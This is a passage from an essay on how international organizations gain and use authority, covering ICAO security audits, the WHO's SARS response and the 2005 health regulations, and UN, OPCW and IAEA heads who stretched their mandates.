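Under the original rules, only the audited government received the report, and ICAO's *Confidentiality* still describes strict physical controls over audit documents. This secrecy makes sense because a list of an airport's weaknesses would be useful to an attacker. But it also meant that a government could not find out whether the foreign airports its citizens flew from were secure.

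In 2007 the Assembly asked the Council to consider limited openness about audit results. All member states can now see two charts for each audited country on a secure website. One shows how well the country has put in place the main elements of an oversight system, and the other shows how far it complies with Annex 17.

In February 2010 the Council added a faster procedure for a "significant security concern". This is a case where a government lets flights continue although basic protection, such as baggage screening, is not working and the risk is immediate. ICAO's *Limited Transparency* sets out the steps:

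1. The auditors tell the government about the problem during the audit.
2. If an ICAO committee confirms it, the government receives written notice within 15 days of the final debriefing.
3. The government has at most another 15 days to act.
4. If it does not fix the problem, ICAO tells all member states that an unresolved concern exists, without giving the details.

The prospect of disclosure seems to have some effect, since governments dealt with 17 preliminary concerns between 2022 and 2024 before ICAO posted them. But the public learns nothing from this procedure, although anyone can look up a country's safety score. Newspapers and passengers therefore cannot put pressure on a government that fails a security audit.

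### Where the mechanism breaks

The audits are mandatory in the sense that every member has agreed to accept them, but ICAO still needs a government's cooperation to enter the country. As with the safety audits, each state signs a memorandum of understanding, and Dobie reported in 2002 that ICAO's experts would need permission before an audit. Governments asked to postpone about 30 percent of the security audits planned for 2022 to 2024, and many of these requests came too late for ICAO to visit another country instead. ICAO completed 84 audits in those three years, 13 of them from documents alone. That is 28 a year, compared with the 40 a year it had budgeted for in 2005 to 2007, although the switch to risk-based monitoring may account for some of the difference.

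ICAO's *USAP Principles* lists sovereignty first and leaves decisions about corrective action to the audited state. ICAO cannot fine a country for a bad audit or close its airports, but other governments can restrict flights or carry out their own inspections. A 1985 US law, for example, required the FAA to assess foreign airports with flights to the United States, using ICAO's standards as the minimum. The audits help such governments decide where to inspect, but a country with few international flights has little to lose from a bad audit.

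By the end of 2024, ICAO had audited 188 of its 193 members at least once. Average compliance with Annex 17 was 70.7 percent. Governments' oversight systems, which ICAO scores separately, averaged 72 percent. The weakest element was quality control, meaning a government's own checks on its airports and airlines, at 55.6 percent. There were 24 unresolved significant security concerns in 11 countries, up from the 13 in five countries that ICAO reported in 2018. The rise could reflect worse security or better detection, and outsiders cannot tell which because the audit reports are secret.

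Members have since set themselves more demanding targets. In October 2025 the Assembly endorsed a new edition of the Global Aviation Security Plan, with global targets and a monitoring system (Bielby 2025). Under the plan, 65 percent of states should score at least 75 percent for their oversight systems by 2027, and 80 percent of states should do so by 2030. At the end of 2024 only 45 percent had reached that score. The same Assembly approved the budget for 2026 to 2028 and created a fund, again voluntary, to fill remaining gaps (Asian Aviation's *ICAO Assembly News in Brief*).

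In a speech quoted by GreenAir News, the United States complained that ICAO has gone "far beyond its proper mandate". It objected to social programmes and climate financing, and named "safety, security and efficiency" as ICAO's proper concerns. Even a critic of ICAO's growth now regards security, a task the founders never gave it, as part of its core work.

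## Acting first and legalising afterwards: the WHO, SARS and the 2005 health regulations

During the 2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), the secretariat of the World Health Organization (WHO) used powers that no treaty or regulation clearly gave it. Two years later, WHO's members wrote most of those powers into binding law, the International Health Regulations of 2005. ICAO, by contrast, had made its security audits compulsory only after governments approved the idea.

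### The 1969 regulations

In 1851, governments met in Paris for the first international conference on infectious disease and discussed cholera, plague and yellow fever. They wanted to keep these diseases from spreading without needlessly obstructing trade. Over the next century they agreed on a patchwork of treaties (Fidler 2005, *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security*). In 1951 the WHO's members replaced twelve of these treaties with a single set of regulations, which they renamed the International Health Regulations in 1969. In 1981, after smallpox had been eradicated, they removed it from the diseases the regulations covered, which left cholera, plague and yellow fever, the same three that the Paris conference had discussed.

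The regulations were meant to work as a bargain. The WHO's *International Health Regulations* (1969) required a government to notify the WHO by telegram or telex within 24 hours of learning of a first case, and then to send figures at least weekly during an epidemic. The WHO passed this information to other governments, which in return could not restrict travellers and goods from the affected country beyond the maximum measures in the regulations.

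Governments broke both parts of the bargain. Many imposed excessive restrictions, which gave countries with outbreaks a good reason to hide them.

The WHO could do little when a government did not report an outbreak, because it needed that government's consent to investigate. Article 11 allowed it to share other information from its surveillance programme "when appropriate", but the WHO did not treat this as a general right to publicise unreported outbreaks. Fidler found only one case in which it had publicised an unreported outbreak of a disease on the list. In 1970 the Director-General announced a cholera outbreak in Guinea and admitted that the rules did not support the decision.

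The regulations were also of little use against new diseases. Governments had no duty to report cases of HIV, which was not on the list. In the 1980s some countries began to demand certificates showing that travellers did not have the virus. The WHO replied that these certificates were illegal because the regulations listed the only health documents a country could require. Governments generally ignored this objection. Fidler finds the WHO's argument legally weak, since it would have ruled out a certificate for any new disease, even a scientifically justified one.

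### A slow revision

In May 1995 the Health Assembly asked the Director-General to revise the regulations. The secretariat's first draft, in January 1998, replaced the list of diseases with syndromes (groups of symptoms, such as acute respiratory illness), so a government could report an outbreak before anyone knew its cause. The draft would also have let the WHO use reports from unofficial sources, and it proposed a committee to make binding rulings on disputes, such as one over a trade ban.

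*Revision of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations* (Fidler, 2004) reports that many members disliked the draft. Field trials showed that syndromes were hard to report and that the WHO could not link them to fixed rules for controlling the spread of disease. By early 2001 the secretariat had dropped syndrome reporting. It proposed instead that governments report any public health risk of urgent international concern, and it was also starting to consider chemical and nuclear hazards. The wider scope raised new questions about how the regulations would fit with world trade law. The WHO had first hoped to finish in 1998, but the target slipped to 1999, 2000, 2003 and then 2004.

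In the meantime, the secretariat had found a way to work without new regulations. In 1997 it informally set up what became the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, which gathers reports from many sources, including professional networks on the internet. The WHO then confidentially asks the government concerned whether a report is true. Between January 1998 and March 2002, it used the network to identify and investigate 538 outbreaks in 132 countries. Many involved diseases the existing regulations did not cover.

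WHO officials sometimes described the 1969 regulations as the legal framework for this work, but Fidler considers that description wrong. The Health Assembly did endorse the approach in May 2001, so the WHO was already going beyond the regulations with its members' approval before SARS. Fidler suggests that the network's success may have made the revision seem less urgent.

### What the WHO did in 2003

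SARS, a previously unknown form of pneumonia, appeared in China in November 2002 and spread to about 30 countries within months. The WHO counted 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths. Its Director-General was Gro Harlem Brundtland, a doctor and former prime minister of Norway.

The Chinese authorities initially denied the outbreak, but the WHO soon heard about it from unofficial sources and began to act on their reports. In March 2003 it issued a global alert, and Brundtland publicly called SARS a "worldwide health threat". The secretariat also used its network to coordinate research and containment around the world.

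In April the WHO went further and advised people not to travel to the most affected parts of mainland China, Hong Kong and Canada. Those governments had not consented, and the WHO's members had never given it a mandate to issue such warnings. It also criticised governments that ignored its guidance, especially China's, for suppressing information. According to Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, this broke with an established practice of not criticising member states in public.

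It is unclear whether any of this was illegal. The 1969 regulations did not cover SARS, so they gave the WHO no basis for its alerts, and its constitution does not expressly provide for global alerts either. The constitution lets the Health Assembly make recommendations to members, but the travel warnings came from the secretariat. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen report that some scholars see a major case of agency slack and others a narrow transgression. A third view is that the constitution's broad purposes justified the measures.

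The affected governments protested in public while working to meet the WHO's criteria for lifting the warnings. Canada objected strongly to the warning for Toronto, but Fidler (2003) points out in *Developments involving SARS, International Law, and Infectious Disease Control* that it did not challenge the WHO's authority to issue one. China's government dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing in April and admitted to many more cases in the capital.

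The warnings had no legal force, but governments cared about them because travellers and businesses might follow them. A government that wanted a warning about its territory lifted had to satisfy the secretariat, which gave the WHO a kind of leverage it had lacked under the 1969 regulations.

The outbreak ended within months, and governments came to regard the WHO's response as a success. The secretariat encouraged this view in a series of publications in 2003 and 2004, in which it argued that its wider role had been justified. The WHO may have been lucky that SARS, though deadly, was not highly contagious. The same measures might have looked much less effective against a disease that spread more easily.

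### From practice to law

On 28 May 2003, less than eleven weeks after the WHO's alert of 15 March, the Health Assembly adopted two resolutions. The first urged governments to take eleven steps against SARS, such as reporting cases promptly and openly. The second dealt with the regulations and asked the Director-General to do three things:

- take account of unofficial reports and check them
- alert the world to a serious threat, after informing the government concerned
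- work with national authorities to assess the threat, if necessary by sending a team

Neither resolution was legally binding, and the WHO was already doing much of this. Fidler considers only the second item arguably new, and thinks it gave political recognition to the global alerts of that spring. David Heymann, who ran the WHO's work on communicable diseases, told the *Washington Post* that the item on unofficial reports tested whether countries still accepted the WHO's use of them: "That way we know that next time we can do what we're doing now."

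The newspaper also reported that the WHO had first proposed putting the new powers straight into the regulations but feared members would reject this. The non-binding resolution let the WHO secure political support before negotiating the binding text.

The secretariat released a complete draft in January 2004, and 39 member states sent written comments. In November, more than 500 delegates from over 150 countries met to negotiate but could not agree. The chair then prepared a compromise text, WHO's *Proposal by the Chair*, for a second session in February 2005, but that session also ended without agreement.

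One of the hardest disputes was over a US proposal to oblige any government with evidence of a deliberate biological, chemical or radiological release to give the WHO information and samples. Brazil and Iran wanted to delete the clause, and critics feared it would draw the WHO into arms control. The final text requires governments to share public health information about unexpected or unusual events whatever their origin, but it does not mention deliberate release or require samples. Delegates also argued about Taiwan, which had suffered a SARS outbreak but was not a WHO member. China, which claims the island, had long blocked its participation, and the regulations do not name Taiwan.

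Negotiators reached agreement on 14 May 2005, and the Health Assembly adopted the regulations on 23 May. They came into force in June 2007 under the WHO's opt-out procedure, so states did not have to ratify them.

### How the 2005 regulations work

Each country must have an office, called a national focal point, that the WHO can reach at any time. When the authorities learn of an unusual health event, they have 48 hours to assess it with a "decision instrument" of four questions:

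1. Could the event do serious harm to public health?
2. Is it out of the ordinary, or did it come as a surprise?
3. Is it reasonably likely to spread to other countries?
4. Could it well lead other countries to restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A cluster of deaths from an unexplained pneumonia would probably meet the first two tests, so a government would have to report it even before identifying the virus or finding a case abroad. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always require notification.

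The WHO may also use reports from other sources. Before acting on one, it must consult the government concerned and try to verify the report. The government has 24 hours to give an initial reply. If the event could be an international emergency, the WHO offers to help assess it. If the government refuses, the WHO can share what it knows with other countries if the risk is great enough. *International Health Regulations*, a commentary published by the American Society of International Law, connects this provision to the secrecy around the early SARS cases.

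The Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern. The regulations define this as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected government and seeks advice from an emergency committee, whose members he or she selects from a roster of experts. But the Director-General makes the final decision and can declare an emergency even if the affected government objects.

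The Director-General can then issue temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers or restricting travel. These lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. Governments have no duty to follow them, but *The WHO's new emergency powers* (Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder, 2014) describes them as authoritative in practice because they guide national and international efforts.

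The Director-General therefore decides both whether an emergency exists and what to recommend about it. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen suggest weakening the incentive to declare emergencies by separating the two decisions, perhaps with a body of member states deciding whether an emergency exists.

The regulations also require every country to develop "core capacities", meaning the ability to detect, assess, report and respond to health threats. The 1969 regulations had mostly required facilities at ports and airports. The new duty extends to local health services and national laboratories, so it reaches much further into domestic government. Countries had five years from 2007 to comply, with possible extensions.

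### Did SARS cause the change?

Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder call the WHO's 2003 measures "extra-legal" and treat them as the model for the 2005 regulations. Fidler agrees that SARS was a tipping point, but he also shows how much the secretariat had proposed before the outbreak.

| Element | Proposed or practised before SARS | During SARS | 2005 regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Syndromes in the 1998 draft; any urgent public health risk by 2001 | A new disease outside the regulations | Any event that may be an international emergency |
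| Unofficial reports | In the 1998 draft; in use from the late 1990s | Used while China denied the outbreak | Allowed, but the WHO must seek verification |
| Recommendations | Time-limited measures, proposed by 2002 | Travel warnings for particular places | Temporary recommendations |
| Declaring an emergency | WHO to assess emergencies that governments had notified | Brundtland declared a worldwide threat | Director-General decides, even if the government disagrees |
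| National capacities | Proposed by 2002 | No new duty | Required of every country |

SARS therefore cannot explain why the regulations cover so many threats or why they allow unofficial reports. There is a stronger case that it influenced the emergency powers. According to Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, earlier proposals had been extremely vague about what the WHO could recommend during an outbreak. Fidler notes that the WHO's advice in 2003 did not fully match those proposals. SARS gave negotiators a concrete example of what an alert and a travel warning could do.

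SARS probably helped the WHO keep to its schedule for revising the regulations after five postponements, but it did not bring the date forward. Fidler cites a WHO report from December 2002, three months before the global alert, that already included a plan to submit the final text in May 2005, the month in which the Health Assembly adopted it. Other events also contributed. The 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States had increased interest in disease surveillance, and avian influenza in Asia gave the negotiations another push in 2004. It is therefore hard to say how long the revision would have taken without SARS, though its first eight years give little reason to think it would have finished on time.

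SARS probably changed what governments would accept more than what the secretariat wanted. This fits the short-window theory quite well, since the secretariat had proposals ready and won political backing within weeks. The travel warnings, which came before any legal approval, also fit the idea of an authority leap. But the regulations were a case of deliberate delegation. Governments had two years to reconsider after the immediate danger passed, and they rejected several powers the secretariat had sought.

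### What states withheld

The WHO did not gain a right of inspection. The secretariat proposed wording for the May 2003 resolution that would have let the WHO carry out on-the-spot studies "after informing the government concerned". The members removed those words from the provision on studies and required collaboration instead. A WHO spokesman said any country could still veto a visit, although some newspapers reported that the organization could now enter a country uninvited. Under the 2005 regulations, the WHO cannot send a team without permission, but it can share its information with other countries if a government refuses its help. IAEA inspectors have much stronger rights in a country with an Additional Protocol.

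Members also refused to create penalties. The compulsory arbitration proposed in 1998 was soon dropped, and a milder procedure for expert advice on disputes was removed in January 2005. Under the final text, arbitration takes place only between governments that have accepted it.

The January 2004 draft would have prohibited many travel and trade restrictions that went beyond the WHO's recommendations, unless another international agreement allowed them. The adopted regulations let governments go further than the WHO advises if they have scientific grounds. A government that seriously disrupts traffic must explain its reasons, and the WHO can ask it to reconsider but cannot overrule it. A country that reported an outbreak promptly could therefore still suffer excessive restrictions, which had been the main weakness of the 1969 bargain.

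The members also provided no money for the core capacities. Under the regulations, countries should help one another "to the extent possible", but ASIL's commentary calls this an "unfunded mandate" because there is no formula for who should contribute. Only a few countries then had the scientific capacity to comply fully. The rest had to build laboratories and surveillance systems by 2012 with no guarantee of outside funding.

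## Secretariat heads who acted beyond their formal authority

Gro Harlem Brundtland issued the SARS travel warnings without asking the WHO's members, who later wrote the power into law. Other heads of international organizations have taken similar risks, with different results. Dag Hammarskjöld, UN Secretary-General from 1953 to 1961, succeeded twice before the Soviet Union campaigned to abolish his post. José Bustani, the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), lost his job in 2002. Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, has kept agency staff at an occupied nuclear plant in Ukraine since 2022.

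These officials stretched their authority in different ways. An official may use a loosely worded power (such as permission to take "necessary steps"), act on a matter the text does not cover, or do something it forbids. Clear examples of the last are rare, because officials nearly always offer a reading under which they complied. Even the European Central Bank had a legal argument for its bond purchases.

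### What the UN Charter leaves open

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, expected its secretary-general to stay out of politics, and he never addressed its Assembly. The UN Charter kept the League's rule that staff take no instructions from governments, but it gave the Secretary-General a political role. Article 98 requires him to perform any functions the main UN bodies entrust to him, and Article 99 allows him to bring threats to international peace before the Security Council. Hammarskjöld noted in his 1961 Oxford lecture, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, that legal scholars also read Article 99 as giving the Secretary-General a right to make inquiries and conduct informal diplomacy.

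The Charter's drafters tried to protect the Secretary-General from pressure. They rejected a three-year term because it might make him less independent. They also refused to let member states elect his deputies, who would then have answered to the states rather than to him.

### Beijing, 1954–55

In November 1954, China announced that it had imprisoned 11 American airmen as spies. They had served under the UN Command in the Korean War. The communist government in Beijing had no seat at the UN and no diplomatic relations with the United States.

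Hammarskjöld's memorandum, in the National Library of Sweden's *Peking story (American prisoners in China)*, describes how he was given the task of negotiating. The Americans first wanted the General Assembly to ask its president to do it. On 6 December their ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, said that Washington now preferred the Secretary-General. Hammarskjöld replied that he could not refuse a task given to him under Article 98. That night he decided to ask for a meeting in Beijing with the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai.

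Hammarskjöld had warned the Americans that condemning China would make negotiation harder, but the Assembly's resolution of 10 December both condemned China and called for negotiation. Minutes after the vote, he cabled Zhou. According to a United Nations history of his tenure, he based the talks on his "independent responsibilities as Secretary-General" and not on the resolution. This allowed Zhou to receive him without accepting the Assembly's condemnation, and Zhou agreed six days later. According to a record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Hammarskjöld said he would have gone even without a resolution.

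He had taken fewer political risks than this suggests. Two days before the vote he told Lodge about his plan, saying he had come to inform him, not to consult him. But he also wanted to give Washington a chance to stop him by amending the text. Lodge was enthusiastic. Britain thought it wiser to sound out Zhou first but did not object to the visit. The Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, would not comment officially but made clear that he approved.

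Hammarskjöld still depended on governments to act on what he negotiated. In January, China offered to let the prisoners' families visit, but the US government decided, without consulting him, not to let the families travel. He had handled the announcement of the offer in a way that he thought served American interests, and in a *Letter From the United Nations Secretary-General (Hammarskjöld) to the Secretary of State*, he told John Foster Dulles that he had been "balancing on the outer margin of the permissible". China released the airmen in August 1955, as it opened direct talks with the United States in Geneva, so the release cannot be credited to his mission alone.

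In September 1957 the members unanimously reappointed Hammarskjöld. In his acceptance speech, reproduced in the United Nations' account of that year, he made a broader claim than he had over Beijing, where he at least had a request from the Assembly. He said that a Secretary-General should sometimes act without guidance from the Charter or the main UN bodies, to help fill "any vacuum" in the arrangements for keeping peace.

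### Lebanon, 1958

In May 1958 Lebanon's government accused the United Arab Republic, a union of Egypt and Syria, of arming rebels in Lebanon. In June the UN Security Council (1958) agreed, with the Soviet Union abstaining, to send observers to ensure that no fighters or weapons crossed the border illegally, and it authorised the Secretary-General to take the necessary steps. On 15 July, after a coup in Iraq, American troops landed in Beirut.

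The Soviet Union then vetoed an American proposal that could have brought in UN troop contingents. It also vetoed a Japanese draft that would have let Hammarskjöld take whatever further measures he considered necessary. He told the Council that he would develop the observer group anyway and accept the consequences if members disapproved of how he did it.

Hammarskjöld had good reason to think that the Council's members would not disapprove of his expanding the observer group in Lebanon. The Soviet Union had proposed amendments to the Japanese draft that, according to the *Yearbook of the United Nations* (1958), asked him to carry out the observers' own plan for expansion. The Council rejected the amendments, which also demanded that American troops leave immediately. Three days later he met privately with a group of delegates who were advising him in a personal capacity. According to the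 record in the National Library of Sweden's *Middle East conflict* (1958), he told them that the Soviet delegation had accepted the substance of the Japanese draft "by implication".

Hammarskjöld also wanted observers to work inside Lebanon, not just along the border. The Council's wording was loose enough to allow this, but he needed the agreement of the Lebanese government, which was already refusing to let observers question prisoners because its criminal law specified who could attend an interrogation. He accepted that Lebanon was entitled to interpret its own law.

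UN Peacekeeping reports that the observer group had 200 people on 17 July, 287 on 20 September and 591 in mid-November. Most of the growth therefore came after 21 August, when the General Assembly unanimously asked the Secretary-General to make practical arrangements to help foreign troops leave. He had relied on his own reading of the June resolution for only a month, and the group grew by fewer than 90 people in that time. American troops left by 25 October and the observers by 9 December. A new Lebanese president, acceptable to Muslim leaders, had already done much to calm the country.

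### The Congo and the three-person plan

Hammarskjöld had much more power in the Congo. The country became independent from Belgium in the summer of 1960. Its army mutinied, and Belgian troops intervened. In July the Security Council, with Soviet support, authorised Hammarskjöld to provide military help. By 20 July, 3,500 UN troops had arrived, according to the United Nations.

The mandate did not cover what the force should do if the Congolese government split. In September, President Joseph Kasavubu and Prime Minister Patrice Lumumba tried to dismiss each other. UN officials closed the airports and the capital's radio station, which hurt Lumumba most.

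On 23 September, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the General Assembly that Hammarskjöld had sided with the colonial powers. In the speech, which the Wilson Center Digital Archive holds, he also objected to the office itself, because a single person interpreted and carried out the decisions of the Council and the Assembly. He proposed replacing the Secretary-General with three people, one each from the Western bloc, the socialist states and the neutral states. Time's *The Three Horses* pointed out that the three would have to be unanimous, which would have given the Soviet Union a veto over the UN's executive work.

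Khrushchev explained himself more frankly the next day to Gamal Abdel Nasser, the president of the United Arab Republic. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Conversation Record of N.S. Khrushchev with G.A. Nasser in New York* (1960) quotes him as saying that Hammarskjöld was far from the worst candidate. He worried more that an American-controlled Secretary-General might command an international army after disarmament. Nasser agreed that the UN was working against Lumumba but pointed out that the Security Council had given Hammarskjöld his powers.

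Khrushchev could not remove Hammarskjöld. Three days before Khrushchev's speech, the Assembly had backed the Congo operation by 70 votes to none, while the Soviet bloc and others abstained. After Lumumba's murder, Khrushchev blamed Hammarskjöld for failing to prevent it (*Instructions of N. S. Khrushchev to the CPSU CC*, 1961). The Soviet Union boycotted Hammarskjöld until he died in a plane crash that September. In October it dropped its plan to have three people lead the secretariat (Papers Past, *Soviet ‘Troika’ Plan Dropped*), and U Thant of Burma became the sole head.

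The office survived, but the members became more careful about military mandates. When the Security Council sent a new force to Sinai in 1973, it set a six-month limit and required the Secretary-General to refer back to it anything that might affect the nature of the force. But later secretaries-general have continued Hammarskjöld's practice of offering mediation without waiting for a specific mandate.

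### Bustani's dismissal

Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, took over the OPCW in 1997. The organization checks that countries destroy their chemical weapons and do not make new ones. Its membership grew from 87 to 145 countries while he led it, and in 2000 the members renewed his appointment a year early. He encouraged Iraq to join, which would have required it to admit OPCW inspectors. Nothing in the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibited this, so it is doubtful that he exceeded his authority.

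The United States, which paid more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget, accused Bustani of mismanagement and of seeking inappropriate roles for the organization. He maintained that the real reason was that inspections in Iraq could have weakened the American case for war. A motion of no confidence failed in the OPCW's Executive Council in March 2002. The United States then took the matter to a special conference of all members, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Russia and China voted against his dismissal.

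Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears staff disputes for many international bodies. Migalhas, a Brazilian legal news site, reproduces his argument that "lack of confidence" was too vague a ground for dismissal and that the conference had given in to political pressure. The tribunal ruled on 16 July 2003 (Stanič, 2004). Its *Judgment No. 2232* set the dismissal aside and awarded him compensation. The judges reasoned that an organization's head could not be independent if members could dismiss him at will, because he would be exposed to political pressure.

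A staff tribunal had thus overruled the body in which every member state sits. *Casenote*, a legal commentary on the ruling, considers whether this took the law in a new direction, but stresses that the head of an organization is an employee as well as an officeholder. The ruling strengthened the legal protection of a fixed term but did not give Bustani his job back. His successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, had by then been in office for almost a year.

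### Grossi at Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Its Ukrainian staff kept working under occupation while shelling threatened the site. On 1 September, Rafael Grossi, the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, crossed the front line with a team of experts and arranged for some of them to stay.

The IAEA's Statute does not mention stationing staff at a nuclear plant in a war zone, as Director General Rafael Grossi did at Zaporizhzhia in September 2022. Ukraine's safeguards agreement let inspectors check nuclear material, and the agency could help a member with safety at its request, but a continuing presence meant partly to discourage attacks was new. Grossi needed the consent of both sides. Ukraine had opposed a visit in June because it might seem to legitimise the Russian occupation, but it later agreed.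 Russia let the team in, although two weeks later it and China voted against a Board resolution calling on Russia to end its actions at the plant.

Grossi has had less success getting Russia and Ukraine to accept rules. His proposal for a protection zone around the plant failed. In May 2023 he presented five principles to the Security Council, including that nobody should fire at or from the plant, but neither side signed them. Russia has also at times kept IAEA staff out of parts of the site.

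The IAEA's presence at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant has had practical value. In the autumn of 2025 the plant lost all outside power for a month and relied on diesel generators for cooling. The agency negotiated local ceasefires so that crews could repair the power lines. In early 2026 Russia still held the plant, the six reactors were shut down, and IAEA staff were still there. The agency has not gained a general right to do the same elsewhere.

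### What makes overstepping succeed

| Case | Text | Strongest states | Who bore the cost | Lasting power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Left open | US in favour, USSR privately approving | Almost nobody | Mediation on the Secretary-General's own initiative |
| Lebanon | Left open | US in favour, USSR opposed only to the conditions | Few | None beyond the precedent |
| Congo | Left open | US in favour, USSR hostile from September 1960 | Lumumba and his allies | Members later tightened military mandates |
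| Bustani and Iraq | No clear limit | US opposed | US plans for Iraq, by his account | Stronger legal protection for a fixed term |
| Zaporizhzhia | Silent | Russia and Western states accepted it | Few | None without the consent of those in control |

The attitude of the strongest states best predicts whether these secretariat heads succeeded, as Kreuder-Sonnen would expect. The outcome also depends on whether a hostile power can win a vote. The Soviet Union could not find a majority against Hammarskjöld in 1960. In 2002 the United States removed José Bustani as head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons with only 48 votes from 145 members, because many others abstained or stayed away.

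The number of states harmed seems to matter less than how powerful they are. Brundtland's travel warnings hurt several governments, and the WHO kept the power to issue them. Bustani's approach to Iraq troubled mainly one government, but one powerful enough to organise his dismissal. The OPCW's rapid growth under him was easy to see but didn't protect him, so visible results may do more to make a power last than to save the official who first used it.

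A vaguely worded mandate gives an official a legal defence but not political support. None of these three officials defied a clear prohibition, so their cases cannot show whether strong political support would have been enough without a plausible legal argument. Hans Blix had American support for tougher nuclear inspections but still asked the IAEA's Board for new legal authority. Famous cases are also a biased sample, because officials who overstepped quietly, or considered it and decided against it, left much less of a record.

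### The problem of accountability

Khrushchev's remedy was self-serving, but his complaint was reasonable. An official who both interprets a vague mandate and carries it out has a lot of power, and no voter can remove him. Heupel and colleagues add that authorities can exploit an emergency or even construct one. Kreuder-Sonnen accepts that emergency action weakens democratic control, but sees it as a possible way out of deadlock when the alternative is greater harm.

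Hammarskjöld replied in his Oxford lecture that the Charter allows the main UN bodies to give the Secretary-General political tasks. He said the Secretary-General must then take positions that some governments dislike, but must not serve any national interest in doing so. Hammarskjöld was also open about his plans for Beijing and Lebanon and gave governments a chance to object before he went far.

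The Security Council's power to stop Hammarskjöld in Lebanon was a weaker safeguard than it seemed, because using it required a decision that any permanent member could veto. The deadlock that kept the Council from authorising his actions therefore also kept it from stopping them. In effect, he treated the Council's silence as consent, as a tacit acceptance procedure does, but without a treaty that allowed it. The 1973 Sinai force, by contrast, had a time limit, so its mandate would lapse unless the Council renewed it.

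## Reform after an organization fails: the WHO after Ebola and COVID-19

Governments gave the WHO its emergency powers in response to the 2003 SARS outbreak, which they thought it had handled well. Later outbreaks damaged its reputation, as critics accused it of overreacting to swine flu in 2009 and of reacting too slowly to Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020. After each of these later outbreaks, governments had to decide whether to strengthen the WHO even though many of them blamed it.

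### Swine flu and the charge of overreaction

In April 2009 Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared the first public health emergency of international concern under the 2005 regulations, over a new influenza virus. In June she raised the alert on the WHO's separate pandemic scale to phase 6, the highest. The virus turned out to be hardly worse than seasonal flu. Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder accuse the secretariat of bending the criteria for phase 6 to fit a virus with low mortality. The WHO then advised governments to order vaccines and antiviral drugs that they mostly did not need. It defended itself by saying the phases measured how far a virus had spread, not how many people it killed.

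The WHO made its position worse by withholding the names of its emergency committee's members until the emergency was over. Journalists found that many of them had close ties to drug companies, which had profited from the declaration. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe opened an inquiry in early 2010 and reported grave shortcomings in the WHO's decision-making. The WHO's own review committee, led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, found no misconduct but asked for more openness.

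Kreuder-Sonnen's article for E-International Relations treats the aftermath as a rollback, but if it was one, it was mild. The WHO replaced the six-phase scale in 2013 and encouraged governments to make their own risk assessments. By 2014 it was publishing committee members' names along with their advice. But the regulations did not change, and the Director-General kept the power to declare an emergency.

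Fineberg's committee warned in 2011 that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic and recommended a contingency fund of at least $100 million. Governments created one only after Ebola had killed thousands of people.

### The late alarm over Ebola

The WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said the epidemic was out of control. Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general, declared an international emergency on 8 August, when more than 900 people had already died. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,300 people, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

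Two weeks after the declaration, Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder praised the response as assertive and transparent, and as evidence that the WHO had learned from swine flu. Kreuder-Sonnen later called the same response a fiasco. The WHO had become more open about its decision-making, but this had not made it faster.

The delay had several causes. Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press showed that senior officials had discussed a declaration in early June but worried about angering the affected countries and harming their economies. Members had also cut the budget for outbreak and crisis response from $469 million in 2012–13 to $228 million in 2014–15. The criticism over swine flu may have made Chan more cautious, though its effect is hard to separate from the other pressures on her.

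In July 2015 an independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, concluded that the WHO had neither the capacity nor the culture to run a full emergency response. It also blamed governments, because nearly a quarter of the WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures the WHO had not recommended, which punished the affected countries for reporting outbreaks. The panel suggested an intermediate alert level, so that the Director-General could raise the alarm before an outbreak became a full emergency. It also wanted a way to discourage unjustified travel bans.

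A second panel, convened by Harvard and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, called for a standing emergency committee protected from political pressure. By then the UN had set up its own Ebola mission, in September 2014, because governments doubted the WHO could coordinate the response.

### More money and staff for emergencies

The reforms that followed gave the WHO more operational capacity but no new legal powers. In May 2015 the Health Assembly created the Contingency Fund for Emergencies, which lets the secretariat pay for the first weeks of a response before donors commit money. A year later it approved the Health Emergencies Programme, which put emergency staff at headquarters and in the regional and country offices under one chain of command. Neither decision required a treaty or a change to the regulations.

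Funding was a problem from the start. The programme's budget for 2016–17 was $494 million, an increase of $160 million that the secretariat had to raise from voluntary contributions. By 2017, the fund had received less than half of its $100 million target.

The new arrangements worked well in their first Ebola test. When the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) reported an outbreak in its Équateur province in May 2018, the WHO released money from the fund within hours. The outbreak ended that July after 54 cases.

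Days later, an outbreak that was much harder to contain began in a conflict zone in the east of the country. The WHO sent staff quickly and had an effective experimental vaccine, but the epidemic lasted almost two years and killed nearly 2,300 people. The emergency committee met three times without recommending a declaration, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency only in July 2019, almost a year after the outbreak began. The delay mattered less than in 2014 because the response was already under way. Still, extra staff and money had not settled when the WHO should declare an emergency.

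### COVID-19 and the limits of the 2005 regulations

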